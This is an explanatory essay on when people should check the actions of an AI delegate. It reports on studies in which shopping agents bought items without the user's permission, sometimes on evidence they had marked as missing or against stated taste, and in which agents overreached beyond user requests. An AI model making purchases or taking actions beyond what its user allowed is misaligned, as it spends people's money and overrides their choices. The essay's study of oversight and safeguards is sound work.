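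These categories are too coarse to use as auto-approve settings, because the break-even rate can vary widely within a category. A reply to a delivery company is also a message, but if a mistake loses Ines 15 minutes instead of 1,200, the break-even rate is 20% and she should never read it. A flight is a purchase, and its break-even rate was about 0.5% in the earlier example.

People seem more comfortable delegating purchases when less is at stake. In a survey by American Express, 52% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent buying everyday, low-cost items, and 15% with it buying expensive ones, such as electronics. The 52% is far above the 11% or fewer in Gartner's survey who would let AI make purchase decisions. The difference in wording may explain much of that gap, since a person can be comfortable with an agent buying milk and still want to choose which milk it buys.

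### Why one good record misleads

Suppose that Ines's 1,000 actions were 50 grocery orders, 250 meetings and 700 messages, and that the delegate got 2% of each wrong. It would have made one error with groceries, five with meetings and 14 with messages. Suppose also that she learns of 80% of grocery errors, half of meeting errors and a tenth of message errors. On average she would learn of about five of the 20, as she did.

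| | Groceries | Meetings | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors that come to light | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Error rate she sees | 1.6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Break-even rate | 4% | 1.7% | 0.17% for employer messages |

The delegate is equally reliable with groceries and messages, but to Ines it seems eight times as reliable with messages. Messages look safest to her because she seldom hears about the ones it gets wrong.

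If she goes by the rates she sees, she will rightly stop checking groceries. She will also stop checking meetings, but she will lose almost no time by it, because 2% is so close to the break-even rate. But she will spend about 20 seconds on each message to her employer when she should spend five minutes, and she will lose an average of 13 minutes per message as a result.

Pooling her whole record gives an error rate of about 0.5%. If she applied that rate to her employer's messages, she would check each one for about two minutes, which is still less than half as long as she should.

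If 20 of the messages went to her employer, checking them properly would take 100 minutes a year. If the figures in the first table are right, that would leave her more than five hours better off than not checking them. Checking all 250 meetings for 17 seconds each would take over an hour and leave her about five minutes better off. So it makes sense for her to ignore most of what the delegate does, as long as she or the delegate can pick out the few actions worth reading.

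### When people would let an agent buy without asking

Shimizu and colleagues tested whether AI models can pick out those actions in shopping. They assumed the agent had found a plausible product and asked whether it should buy the product, ask first or leave it alone.

The researchers built cases around clothing and hotel rooms, using concerns from real reviews, such as shoes that fit badly. Each set of cases started from a version where everything favoured buying. The product matched the shopper's taste, the information about it settled the concern, the price was normal, returns were allowed and stock was plentiful. They then changed one factor, or sometimes two, and kept the product the same.

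Fifteen annotators played the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do in each case. One judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each. Even when everything favoured buying, they allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgements. In most of the other judgements, they wanted to confirm first.

Sixteen AI models then faced the same kinds of cases, with instructions to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless truly necessary. When an annotator had not allowed an automatic purchase, Gemini-2.5-Pro bought anyway 39% of the time, the lowest rate. GPT-5.5 did so 51% of the time, and Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest rate, 87%. The sixteen did not include the newest flagship models.

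The models differed from the annotators in particular ways:

- **Product evidence.** Some models bought when the information was missing or contradictory, and in 60% of those purchases the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.
- **Reversibility.** When the user's instruction was the most permissive, the models held back on only 17% of final-sale clothes and 10% of nonrefundable rooms. The annotators agreed with each other most about final sales, and nearly all wanted to confirm first.
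- **Price.** The models almost never bought above a limit the user had stated. Below it, with permissive instructions, they paid little attention to how much they were spending.
- **Urgency.** A warning that stock was low made the models more willing to buy a product they had no evidence about, by 12 percentage points under the most permissive instruction.

The models also bought 89% of the products that the case described as a poor match for the user's taste. The annotators allowed an automatic purchase in 29% of their judgements of such cases. In this kind of preference error, the delegate has the information it needs but buys the product anyway, so a better model of what Ines likes wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

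This is partly because the instructions pushed the models to buy. When the user told them to ask if they had any doubt, no model bought without good evidence. But the models then completed only 34% of the purchases where everything was favourable, compared with 97% under the most permissive wording. Rewording the instruction mostly made the models buy more or less of everything, without matching their purchases to what a particular person wanted.

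### Learning where one person wants to be asked

The annotators disagreed a lot, so Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to some of each annotator's judgements and tested it on the rest. With 30 to 40 judgements to learn from, the models predicted whether an annotator would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79%, ranging from 61% to 93% across annotators.

That is encouraging for so little data, but not good enough to control a payment card. In a related test, always guessing an annotator's more common answer was right 68% of the time, and annotators had not allowed about a third of the purchases that the best learned boundaries would have let through.

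The learned line didn't transfer between clothing and hotels. A model trained on one and tested on the other was right only 31% to 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the three possible answers. Models tested on the same domain they were trained on were right 83% to 91% of the time. The researchers could test this on only one person, a member of their own team, so it is weak evidence about people in general. But the annotators as a group also treated clothing and hotels differently, allowing automatic purchases in 50% of hotel judgements and 25% of clothing ones.

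If this holds more widely, Ines's delegate can't infer from her grocery settings when she wants to approve a hotel. She would have to tell it again for each kind of errand, even though her trust may carry over, as people's did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Thirty or forty answers are far fewer than 1,800 clean checks, but they only show when she wants to be asked, not how often the delegate is wrong.

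The study has other limits. The annotators came from the researchers' own network, two were or became authors, and all were role-playing with no money at stake. Nobody judged the same case twice, so part of the disagreement between annotators could come from individuals being inconsistent. The study also covers only purchases. Reversibility and evidence should matter for messages as well, but no comparable test shows which replies people would let a delegate send.

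### Reserving review for the cases that need it

Shimizu and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which a second AI model read the product information before each purchase and judged whether it settled the user's concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the user. This stopped every automatic purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 questions, compared with 657 under a rule of always asking. Relying on the agent's own reading of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the purchases based on weak evidence.

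The result comes from tidy descriptions in which the researchers had planted the missing evidence, and real product pages are messier. The second model also checked only the evidence, so it would approve a nonrefundable room or a jacket Ines dislikes, as long as the page answered her question about the fit. A delegate would need other triggers to catch those purchases. According to PYMNTS, a system called the Legal Context Protocol already stops high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

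Even when an agent asks permission at the right moment, the user may approve an action they should have refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background. One group wrote rules in advance that allowed an action, required the agent to ask first, or forbade the action, depending on the consequences. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent still took 148 actions in this group that went beyond what people had requested, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. In an analysis Yan calls exploratory, this group approved such actions more often than people who had written no rules.

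The rules sent most of the doubtful actions to a person, who let many of them through. People might give each request more attention if they received fewer, which is the hope behind selective review, but Yan's study didn't test that.
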